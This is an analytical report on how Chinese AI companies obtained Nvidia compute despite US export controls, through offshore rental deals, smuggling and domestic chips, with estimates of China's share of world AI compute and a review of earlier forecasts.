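Datasection can cancel the contract if US rules on China tighten. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said that in the worst case it might have to stop operations for about a week while it found another customer. If he is right, a rule change would hurt Tencent much more than Datasection.

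### Getting the data out and the model back

A customer can usually send its code and data over the internet and control the rented machines from China. Very large data sets are harder to send. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. Together, the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and they loaded the data there to train a model.

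The company thought uploading the 80 terabytes could take months. That is plausible for an ordinary business connection, since the upload would take about 74 days at 100 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take less than a day. Hard drives are therefore a convenience for a company without a fast international link, and stopping them at customs would not stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad.

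Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country.

The results were much smaller than the data. The engineers took home several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Even a slow connection could transfer that much in about a day.

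The company also tried to avoid attention. It had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to check more strictly who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers had packed all their drives together on the 2024 trip, but in 2025 they split them between four suitcases to make customs less suspicious.

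A lawful customer might still hide its identity, because Nvidia can refuse to supply a data centre even when the law allows it. But this secrecy also makes it harder to check that the customer is lawful.

### Why renting was lawful, and where the limits were

US export law covers the movement of items, and a rented chip does not move. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying, "By design, the export rules allow clouds to be built" by approved firms outside controlled countries. The spokesperson added that winning these clouds' business helped keep American technology in the lead.

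The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule might have restricted these rentals. According to TechSpot, it would have banned leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers. But Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Huang and Lin that overseas buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which could have included a ban on Chinese users. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it was clear how strict those conditions would be.

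Three limits remained, including a licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies buying chips for their own sites abroad and BIS's May 2025 warning about weapons and military intelligence uses.

The third limit was the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American technology. Tom's Hardware considers the INF Tech deal legitimate partly because the list did not include INF Tech, Indosat or Fudan University, which sent representatives to the negotiations. It is less clear whether listing INF Tech would have blocked the deal, since a company that rents computing power never receives a chip. Critics feared that blacklisted companies could rent computing power in the same way.

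The ownership limit still allowed Chinese investment. Datasection was raising ¥50 billion from a Singapore-based investor, owned by a Chinese citizen, that wanted to keep its stake below a third. An Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to Singapore filings that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A customer that finances the company it rents from may have more influence than the ownership test accounts for, though neither arrangement shows that a Chinese company secretly owned the chips.

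The host countries had few objections. After the hard-drive story appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The permit Malaysia introduced a month later covers chips that leave or pass through the country, so it does not affect chips that stay in Johor and are used by customers in Beijing.

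### The big internet companies

Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia by November 2025. OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* attributes this to two people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily since Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April. Smuggling also increased in those months, so losing the H20 as a legal option seems to have pushed buyers towards both smuggling and offshore training.

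A data centre executive in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that renting was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and comply with the rules. TechSpot reports that the rented clusters typically used chips related to the A100 and H100.

ByteDance also rented in Europe. Nscale, a British neocloud, supplied a Singapore company called Spring with more than 2,000 B200s at a data centre in Norway. Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*) and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer.

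In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. One deal would let Tencent use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The GB300 combines Nvidia's CPUs with B300s, a faster version of the B200.

Tencent's deals with Datasection are the largest for which a chip count is public. They cover most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwells, which comprise 5,000 B200s for Osaka and 10,000 B300s for Sydney. Datasection will not name its customer. Tencent says its use of cloud services is "transparent and legal", and Ishihara said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips. If so, at least some American officials knew about an offshore cluster of this kind and allowed it, though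 Ishihara did not say whether they knew who the customer was.

### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models on benchmarks. A week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules to build the model.

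*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Buying the servers without a licence would have been a violation, but using someone else's in Thailand might have been legal.

Other reports confirm parts of this. Three people familiar with the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had a way to access Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

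Moonshot may have done most of K3's training on chips other than the Blackwells. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba's cloud business supplied. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal or say which chips it involved.

Nobody has said publicly where that cluster is. Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent foreign-owned chips overseas and lease them to customers in China, so Moonshot could have used chips abroad without dealing with a foreign company. If the chips were H200s in mainland China, they were probably smuggled, because very few licensed H200s had arrived there by July. If they were in Malaysia, Alibaba could have rented them legally. K3 could therefore have been built mainly with smuggled chips or mainly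 with legally rented ones.

Semafor adds that Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from several cloud providers. The accounts may differ because each source knew about a different part of that capacity.

K3 shows that a Chinese lab could get close to the leading models without a cluster as big as the largest American ones, which had 100,000 chips or more by early 2025. Tencent, a known rental customer, may have had more computing power than the cluster that reportedly trained K3. Its 15,000 Blackwells have the computing power of about 35,000 H100s, well above that of the cluster's 20,000 H200s. But Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He gave no evidence, but if he is right, Moonshot needed less compute than it would have needed to reach the same level alone.

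### The BIS review and Moonshot's search for more chips

A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies were getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the staff were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that send chips to China and another of countries with chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Remote use was an unusual subject for enforcement officers because it was not illegal.

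The controls were almost four years old by then, and BIS was still working out where the rental trade took place. The Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of concerns about diversion. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle doubts about BIS's authority over cloud contracts, had passed the House 369 to 22 in January but had still not passed the Senate in November.

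Moonshot kept looking for chips, and in early November 2026 CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted them for inference (running a finished model for users) but had also asked about training. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that, as of November 6, US law did not stop cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers.

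A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne on November 12 reported that some other Chinese companies had also hurried to contact data centres about reserving capacity. They feared that a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's founder would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

BIS issued its new rule the same month. Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to access Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, $150 million would have rented about 1,800 chips for three years.

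### How much compute Chinese firms rent

There is no sound estimate of how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. Cloud companies do not publish how much they sell to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know without rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Epoch AI studied 1,604 Chinese AI job advertisements but could not work out how much compute each lab had. Its best guess was that Chinese labs rarely use domestic chips to train large models from scratch.

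*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only lower and upper bounds for the amount rented, 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. Large American cloud companies own around 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022. The upper bound is hard to believe because it would be more than half of what these companies own, and they have many other customers. The lower bound is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

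Dean's assumption in *AI 2027* implies that China was using computing power equivalent to about 450,000 H100 chips in third countries in early 2025. This figure includes some chips that smugglers would later take to China.

The documented cases give a minimum for the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. The table counts eight GPUs per server where only the number of servers is public, treats chips of unknown type as H100s, and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.3–2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e).

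| Customer | Location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI developer | Malaysia | about 2,400, type unknown | 2,400 |
| Unnamed Beijing technology firm | Malaysia | about 1,600, type unknown | 1,600 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | 5,300–5,800 |
| Tencent (through Datasection) | Osaka and Sydney | up to 15,000 B200s and B300s | 34,500–37,500 |
| ByteDance (through Nscale) | Norway | more than 2,000 B200s | 4,600–5,000 |
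| Tencent (through Nscale) | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s, planned | 13,800–15,000 |
| **Total** | | **about 29,000** | **62,000–67,000** |

The unnamed Beijing firm took over a lease on 200 servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. The table leaves out Moonshot's chips in Thailand because nobody has said how many there were. It also leaves out Alibaba's 20,000-chip cluster because it may be in China.

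The capacity in the table may never all have been in use at once. The hard-drive company may have needed its servers for only a few months, and the Sydney site was not due to start until July 2026. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) gives that start date, but also reports that Datasection said it was already operating 20,180 GPUs in Japan, Australia and Thailand in May. The two are hard to reconcile unless the company was counting chips that were not yet serving customers.

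Even so, the true total is probably much higher. Nscale's $3 billion of deals would pay for about 37,000 chips at Datasection's price of roughly $81,000 per chip for three years, but the two Nscale deals in the table account for only 8,000. Nscale's terms may differ, but if the estimate is roughly right, this British company had more Chinese business than all the other cases combined.

The market's reaction to the new rule also suggests that the rental trade is large. By late November, rents for B300s were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysian projects dependent on Chinese demand were at risk. These effects would be surprising if Chinese companies rented only a few tens of thousands of chips.

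The 62,000–67,000 H100e of documented rentals in the table is about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, but that estimate includes a large allowance for chips that nobody has found. Prosecutors' specific allegations and plea deals cover only about 30,000 H100e of smuggled chips, about half the documented rental total.

### Renting compared with owning smuggled chips

In November 2026 Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% more than the going rate in the United States (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

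Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. The owner had bought the servers from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It is unknown how that firm got them, and Bloomberg could not confirm that anyone had an export licence.

The owner of the servers in Qingyang borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) to buy them, or about $940,000 each. Datasection paid about $417,000 per B300 server under a December 2025 agreement and $512,000 under a May 2026 one. The Qingyang servers cost about twice as much, close to the premium Epoch AI found for smuggled chips.

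Renting abroad also makes it easier to get a large cluster. The Qingyang deal covers 256 GPUs, while the Sydney site was to start with 10,000. Ishihara said in late 2025 that 10,000 should now be the minimum for AI models, double what had been enough six months earlier. He has a commercial interest in that claim because he sells large clusters, but training a leading model does require thousands of chips on one fast network. Smugglers have delivered thousands of chips to a single buyer, but the buyer has to connect and repair them without Nvidia's help. Nvidia said the companies in the Qingyang deal were not its customers and did not receive its support.

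Offshore customers can also ask for the newest chips as soon as a data centre has them. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies were negotiating for systems from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East soon after Nvidia introduced it in January 2026. Smugglers have to wait until enough of the new machines are on sale abroad for some to be diverted.

Renting was also safer for large companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, which do business around the world and would have risked a great deal by buying smuggled servers. A legal lease left them with little to hide from regulators. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein Research, thought renting might remain "the more attractive choice for Chinese tech groups" even after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

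The main drawback of renting is that a customer can suddenly lose access to the chips. Datasection's right to cancel and the end of Moonshot's Indonesian deal show how quickly a change in US policy can affect the customer. The customer also has to trust a foreign company with its data and its unfinished model. Authorities can seize smuggled chips in transit, but US officials would find it much harder to act against a server already in Qingyang.

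Developers save copies of a model during training, so a customer that downloads them regularly can continue its work elsewhere if it loses access. At one byte per parameter, even Kimi K3 would fit into 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over six hours. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger, but still small enough to send back to China.

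Chinese companies seem to use whichever route is easier at the time. In June 2025, people in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder, which was pushing companies to rent abroad. By November 2026, buyers feared a crackdown on both. AI labs were trying to reserve capacity overseas, while traders in China were stockpiling smuggled chips.

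## How far the leaks narrow the compute gap

At the end of 2025, China had about 5.5% of the world's AI compute, counting only chips it had bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips raise its share to about 8.5%, and rented ones to perhaps 13%. The smuggling figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the rental figure is close to guesswork.

### China's share with and without smuggling

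Epoch AI does not publish these shares, but its rounded figures imply them. The chips in known smuggling allegations come to almost 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI estimates is a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made domestically. That total was therefore about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is 660,000 H100e, or about 3% of the world's stock, so the world had about 22 million H100e.

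| Smuggled compute (H100e) | Calculation (millions) | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 ÷ 22 | 5.5% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 ÷ 22 | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 ÷ 22 | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 ÷ 22 | 12.7% |

The world total stays the same in every row, because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips to somebody outside China.

The five largest US cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are a convenient stand-in for the American side. They owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share was about 15.6 million H100e, or 13 times China's legal and domestic compute. Including smuggled chips in China's total lowers the ratio to a little over 8.

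### A third of China's compute, or 3% of the world's

Smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, which is 35% of China's 1.86 million and 3% of the world's 22 million. People quote both percentages to show how much smuggling matters.

Smuggling shifted three percentage points of world compute to China, which cut the American lead, measured as a ratio, by more than a third. People who think the controls work despite the leaks will prefer to quote the 3%, since a shift of that size leaves the United States far ahead. Those who want better enforcement will point out that a third of China's compute was smuggled, so Chinese companies would have had that much less to work with without smuggling.

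The "third" also doesn't account for some chips being more useful than others. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. By ChinaTalk's count, China legally bought about 217,000 H100e of A100s, A800s and H800s before the rules tightened in October 2023. If those are the only legal Nvidia chips well suited to training, smuggled chips made up about three-quarters of the training-class Nvidia compute inside China.

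### Checking the totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a more direct figure for legal and domestic compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold in recent years, or a little over a million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings this to about 1.7 million, again about 8.5% of the total. Using a world total of 22 million instead of 20 million barely changes the result.

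ChinaTalk's count is higher, at almost 1.4 million H100e, with about 463,000 from legal imports and 904,000 from Chinese-made chips. The difference comes mostly from smaller Chinese chip designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon, which account for about 204,000. Epoch AI's ownership data covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China. Including the others would add about one percentage point to China's share.

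Chinese statistics provide another check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. An exaflop here is a billion billion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion per second, so IDC's forecast equals 1.05 million H100e, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a later government speech that put the year-end total at 1,590 exaflops. If that also means 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is more than the legal and domestic total but less than the total with smuggling. It is unclear whether the government counts servers that companies bought on the black market.

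China's share is slightly larger in the newest data. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72% of the world's AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The 10% may include some smuggled chips, because importing them is not a crime in China and some smugglers apparently declare them. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

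### Adding what Chinese firms rent

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, even if a Chinese company is the only user.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could use about 1.03 million H100e through the cloud, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It set a range for each known project, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King thinks the true number is probably near her lower bound of 670,000, if the reports behind it are accurate.

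| What is counted | China's compute (H100e) | Share of world | Five US companies' compute compared with China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 13 to 1 |
| With smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 8 to 1 |
| With smuggled and rented chips | 2.9 million | 13% | 5 to 1 |

Using the ends of ChinaTalk's rental range instead gives China 11–17% of the world's compute. The share would be 9.5% if smuggling and rental were both at their low ends and 21% if both were at their high ends, though they are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The rental deals with a public chip count would add only 0.3 percentage points, so almost all of the rental estimate is extrapolation.

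ChinaTalk's demand study does not settle the matter, because its total depends on the share of chips it assumes are in use. It estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e for its known workloads, then assumes that about 20% of all Chinese chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, too few to include any rented chips, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

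ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. One of its readers objected that this delay should not prevent training. That seems right, because chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same building during training, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already training models in Southeast Asia. Distance would matter more if a developer tried to split a single training run across clusters in several countries.

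The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years, about as long as a chip stays useful. Until November 2026, a rental contract could therefore be worth almost as much to a developer as owning the chips, provided nobody cancelled it.

### The older estimate for 2024

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1–40%) and 6% of the inference capacity (range 1–30%). The inference share is lower because China also bought about a million H20s that year, which mainly added inference capacity.

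Epoch AI's estimate of a third is much higher than CNAS's, partly because it covers all the computing power China had accumulated by the end of 2025, while CNAS counted only acquisitions in 2024. Smuggled computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and legal H20 sales stopped that April. CNAS also counted Huawei's chips generously. It assumed that TSMC had made enough silicon for 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs and counted them all as capacity acquired in 2024, although Huawei assembled many of them later. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those chips alone would equal 580,000–860,000 H100e, several times the total smuggled that year.

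### The gap without the leaks

Subtracting the smuggled and rented chips leaves China with 5.5% of the world's compute. Without leaks, its share would probably have been higher than that, because Chinese companies would have looked for substitutes. In 2024, for example, they could still have bought more H20s, though they would have needed about a million extra to replace the computing power smuggled in that year.

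The leaks can also be compared with the computing power China would have had without the controls. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. A comment defending *AI 2027*, in the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, puts American investment at four to five times Chinese investment. If compute had followed spending, China would have had 3.1–3.9 million H100e instead of 1.2 million. Smuggling alone offset between a quarter and a third of that shortfall, and smuggling and rental together offset 60–90% of it.

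This comparison is rough because it applies one year's spending to chips that companies bought over several years, and because it relies on ChinaTalk's rental estimate. Chinese companies would probably also have spent more if they had been allowed to buy the best chips, which would make the shortfall larger and the leaks' share of it smaller. Still, the comparison suggests that the controls limited the compute available to China much less than the legal and domestic figures imply.

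### Other things that moved the gap

Legal sales have also added to China's computing power. The H20s it imported before April 2025 had about a third as much computing power as all the smuggled chips, and they raised its share of world compute by one percentage point. H200 sales have added little so far, but they could have added much more. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. The smuggled chips have less than a quarter of the computing power of three million H200s.

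Chinese factories are becoming a larger source of compute for China than smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is more than its median estimate of the compute smuggled into China over two years.

But some of this "domestic" production depends on another leak, of foreign parts. Huawei's main chip in 2025 used processor silicon from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Counting these chips as domestic makes China look more self-sufficient than it is, and it leaves smuggled parts out of the smuggling total. Yet even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories made, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

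American spending has affected the gap more than anything else. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of the chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is slightly more than China's stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

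If we count only Nvidia's output, the world would have about 45 million H100e by the end of 2026. The chips smuggled through 2025 would be 1.5% of that, down from 3%. To keep the smuggled share at 3%, smugglers would have to bring in another 690,000 H100e in 2026, more than they brought in during 2024 and 2025 combined. China's legal and domestic share would fall to just under 5%, even with Huawei's much higher production.

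The largest sites show the same difference in scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, almost three years after workers began clearing the land. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all of China's legal and domestic compute at the end of 2025.

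### Black-market prices as evidence of scarcity

If smuggling and rental gave Chinese companies all the compute they wanted, chips would cost little more in China than in the United States. In 2024, few buyers had to pay much more. CNAS found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. It also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Epoch AI found higher markups, of 1.5 to 2 times, but it compared black-market prices with manufacturers' prices.

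Prices in China rose sharply in 2026. In late 2025, a server with eight B300s sold there for around 4 million yuan, only slightly more than the US price of about $550,000. By April it cost 7 million yuan ($1 million), according to The Next Web (2026). *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), found asking prices above 15 million yuan in September and 17 million (about $2.5 million) on October 10.

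Downing (2026) put the price of a B300 system at $2.8 million in early November in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million later that month, or five to six times the American price.

These are mostly asking prices, and it is unclear how many servers sell at them. Caijing followed a broker, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August to check whether the B300s he had heard about existed. When he learned online that the owner of some B300s was staying at a hotel in the city, he went there and found 40 or 50 people in the lobby and on the street outside. Everyone he asked was another middleman, and after two months he had not closed a deal. Several brokers offering the same server could make supply look larger than it is, and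 false offers could make the price look higher.

However, other prices also suggest that Chinese buyers lack easy access to Blackwells. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with A100s, a chip first sold in 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Buyers with easy access to Blackwells would have little reason to compete for chips that old. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites a Shenzhen reseller who said B300s had sold out and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

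Rental prices show that the shortage was specific to China. B300 rents inside China rose by almost 10% between mid-November and early December 2026, according to 方, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. If the cause were growing demand for AI everywhere, rents should have risen in both countries.

Industry sources attributed the price increase to both the crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* also reports that many Chinese technology companies avoided having Nvidia hardware on their own books because they feared US sanctions. The price increase is therefore good evidence that enforcement reduced supply in 2026, but it does not show that the controls were working in 2024 and 2025, when most of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate arrived.

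China could also have a lot of compute in total despite the high price, which shows only what buyers will pay for one more server. A company that already has 20,000 chips can keep using them whatever new ones cost. But expanding becomes very expensive. Matching the computing power of the 20,000 chips that reportedly trained Kimi K3 would take about 1,000 B300 servers, which would cost $550 million at the American price and $3 billion at the black-market price of early December.

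### What Chinese developers say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CNAS. Smuggled chips were still fairly cheap at the time. A company that wants to stay on good terms with investors, customers and American regulators may rule out smuggled chips, however cheap they are.

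Spending decisions are better evidence than statements. 方 reports, citing Reuters, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. These three have more money and better access to foreign data centres than almost any other company in China. They would have little reason to switch if they expected to get enough Nvidia chips, although pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips may also have influenced them.

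Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but that they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

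If Huawei's chips deliver less than their rated speed, China has less usable compute than the totals suggest, and smuggled chips make up a larger share of it. ChinaTalk credits Huawei with about 700,000 H100e. If the real figure were half that, China's legal and domestic compute would be about 850,000 H100e, and smuggled chips would account for 44% of the national total instead of 35%.

### Scattered chips and the needs of one developer

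The smuggled chips also provide less usable computing power than their rated speed implies. Nvidia will not repair or support them, and many arrived in batches of a few dozen or a few hundred. A hospital or small cloud company can run models on such a batch, but a developer cannot build a large training cluster from servers that belong to dozens of companies in different cities. If a third of the smuggled chips were broken or idle, China's share of world compute, excluding rental, would be 7.5% instead of 8.5%.

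However, a single developer needs only a small part of the national total. Kimi K3's reported 20,000 chips are about 1% of China's compute, including smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese developers together use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training and research. It assumes that a training chip is available for about 2,300 hours a year, which implies a pool of about 128,000 H100e. The smuggled chips could supply five times that amount. A well-funded Chinese lab can therefore train a strong model despite the 8-to-1 gap between countries, and smuggling can help it do so without closing that gap.

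This argument is also limited because ChinaTalk based its figure on what Chinese labs are known to have done, starting with DeepSeek's disclosed training run. Those labs were already short of chips, so the figure reflects the computing power they manage with, which may be much less than they would use if they could get more.

American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had just under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. xAI had about as much as all the smuggled chips combined, which leaves roughly 3.3 million for OpenAI and Anthropic, or an average of 1.65 million each. China's total compute, including smuggled chips, was only slightly more than that average. Labs use much of their compute to test ideas and serve customers, so a company that has enough compute for one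 big training run may still fall behind on everything else.

Leading projects also keep getting larger. The world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. A stock of smuggled chips that would have filled two data centres the size of the largest in mid-2025 would fill little more than half of Colossus 2.

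So far, the compute gap has not produced an equally large gap in model quality. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a "G7+" group of countries as equal in AI models, but rates the G7+ as dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure.

### How the forecasts did

The compute gap lasted through 2025 and probably widened in 2026, at least in chips each side owns. Most forecasters who expected a gap were right, but several badly underestimated the leaks.

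| Forecast | Did the gap turn out as expected? | Was the leakage assumption right? |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Gave no figure for the gap | Far too low |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No: Chinese chip production stayed far behind | Did not rely on smuggling or rental |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Yes, so far | Too low on smuggling; left out rental |
| Dean (*AI 2027*), April 2025 | Yes, if rental is counted | About right overall |
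| CFR | Yes: Huawei is below 4% of Nvidia's output | Did not depend on it |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

CNAS's 2023 forecast was the furthest off. Its middle estimate was that a concerted effort would smuggle 12,500 chips in 2024, about a fifth of the low end of Epoch AI's range for that year (66,000). Some of CNAS's simulations produced totals in the hundreds of thousands, but CNAS treated those as extreme cases.

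Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, but so far chips have limited China more. His forecast extended to the end of the decade, so he could still be right, but only if Huawei's output grows much faster than Epoch AI expects.

Amodei was right that smugglers would not deliver millions of chips. But he thought $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and smuggling probably exceeded that. At about $25,000 per chip in 2024 and $31,000 in 2025, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling were worth roughly $13 billion. He also did not discuss offshore rental, which may have given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling did.

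Dean's forecast looks the most accurate. If compute had grown steadily along his forecast path, the world would have had about 19 million H100e by the end of 2025, and it actually had 20–22 million. He expected China to use about 12% of the world's compute, close to the 13% estimated above.

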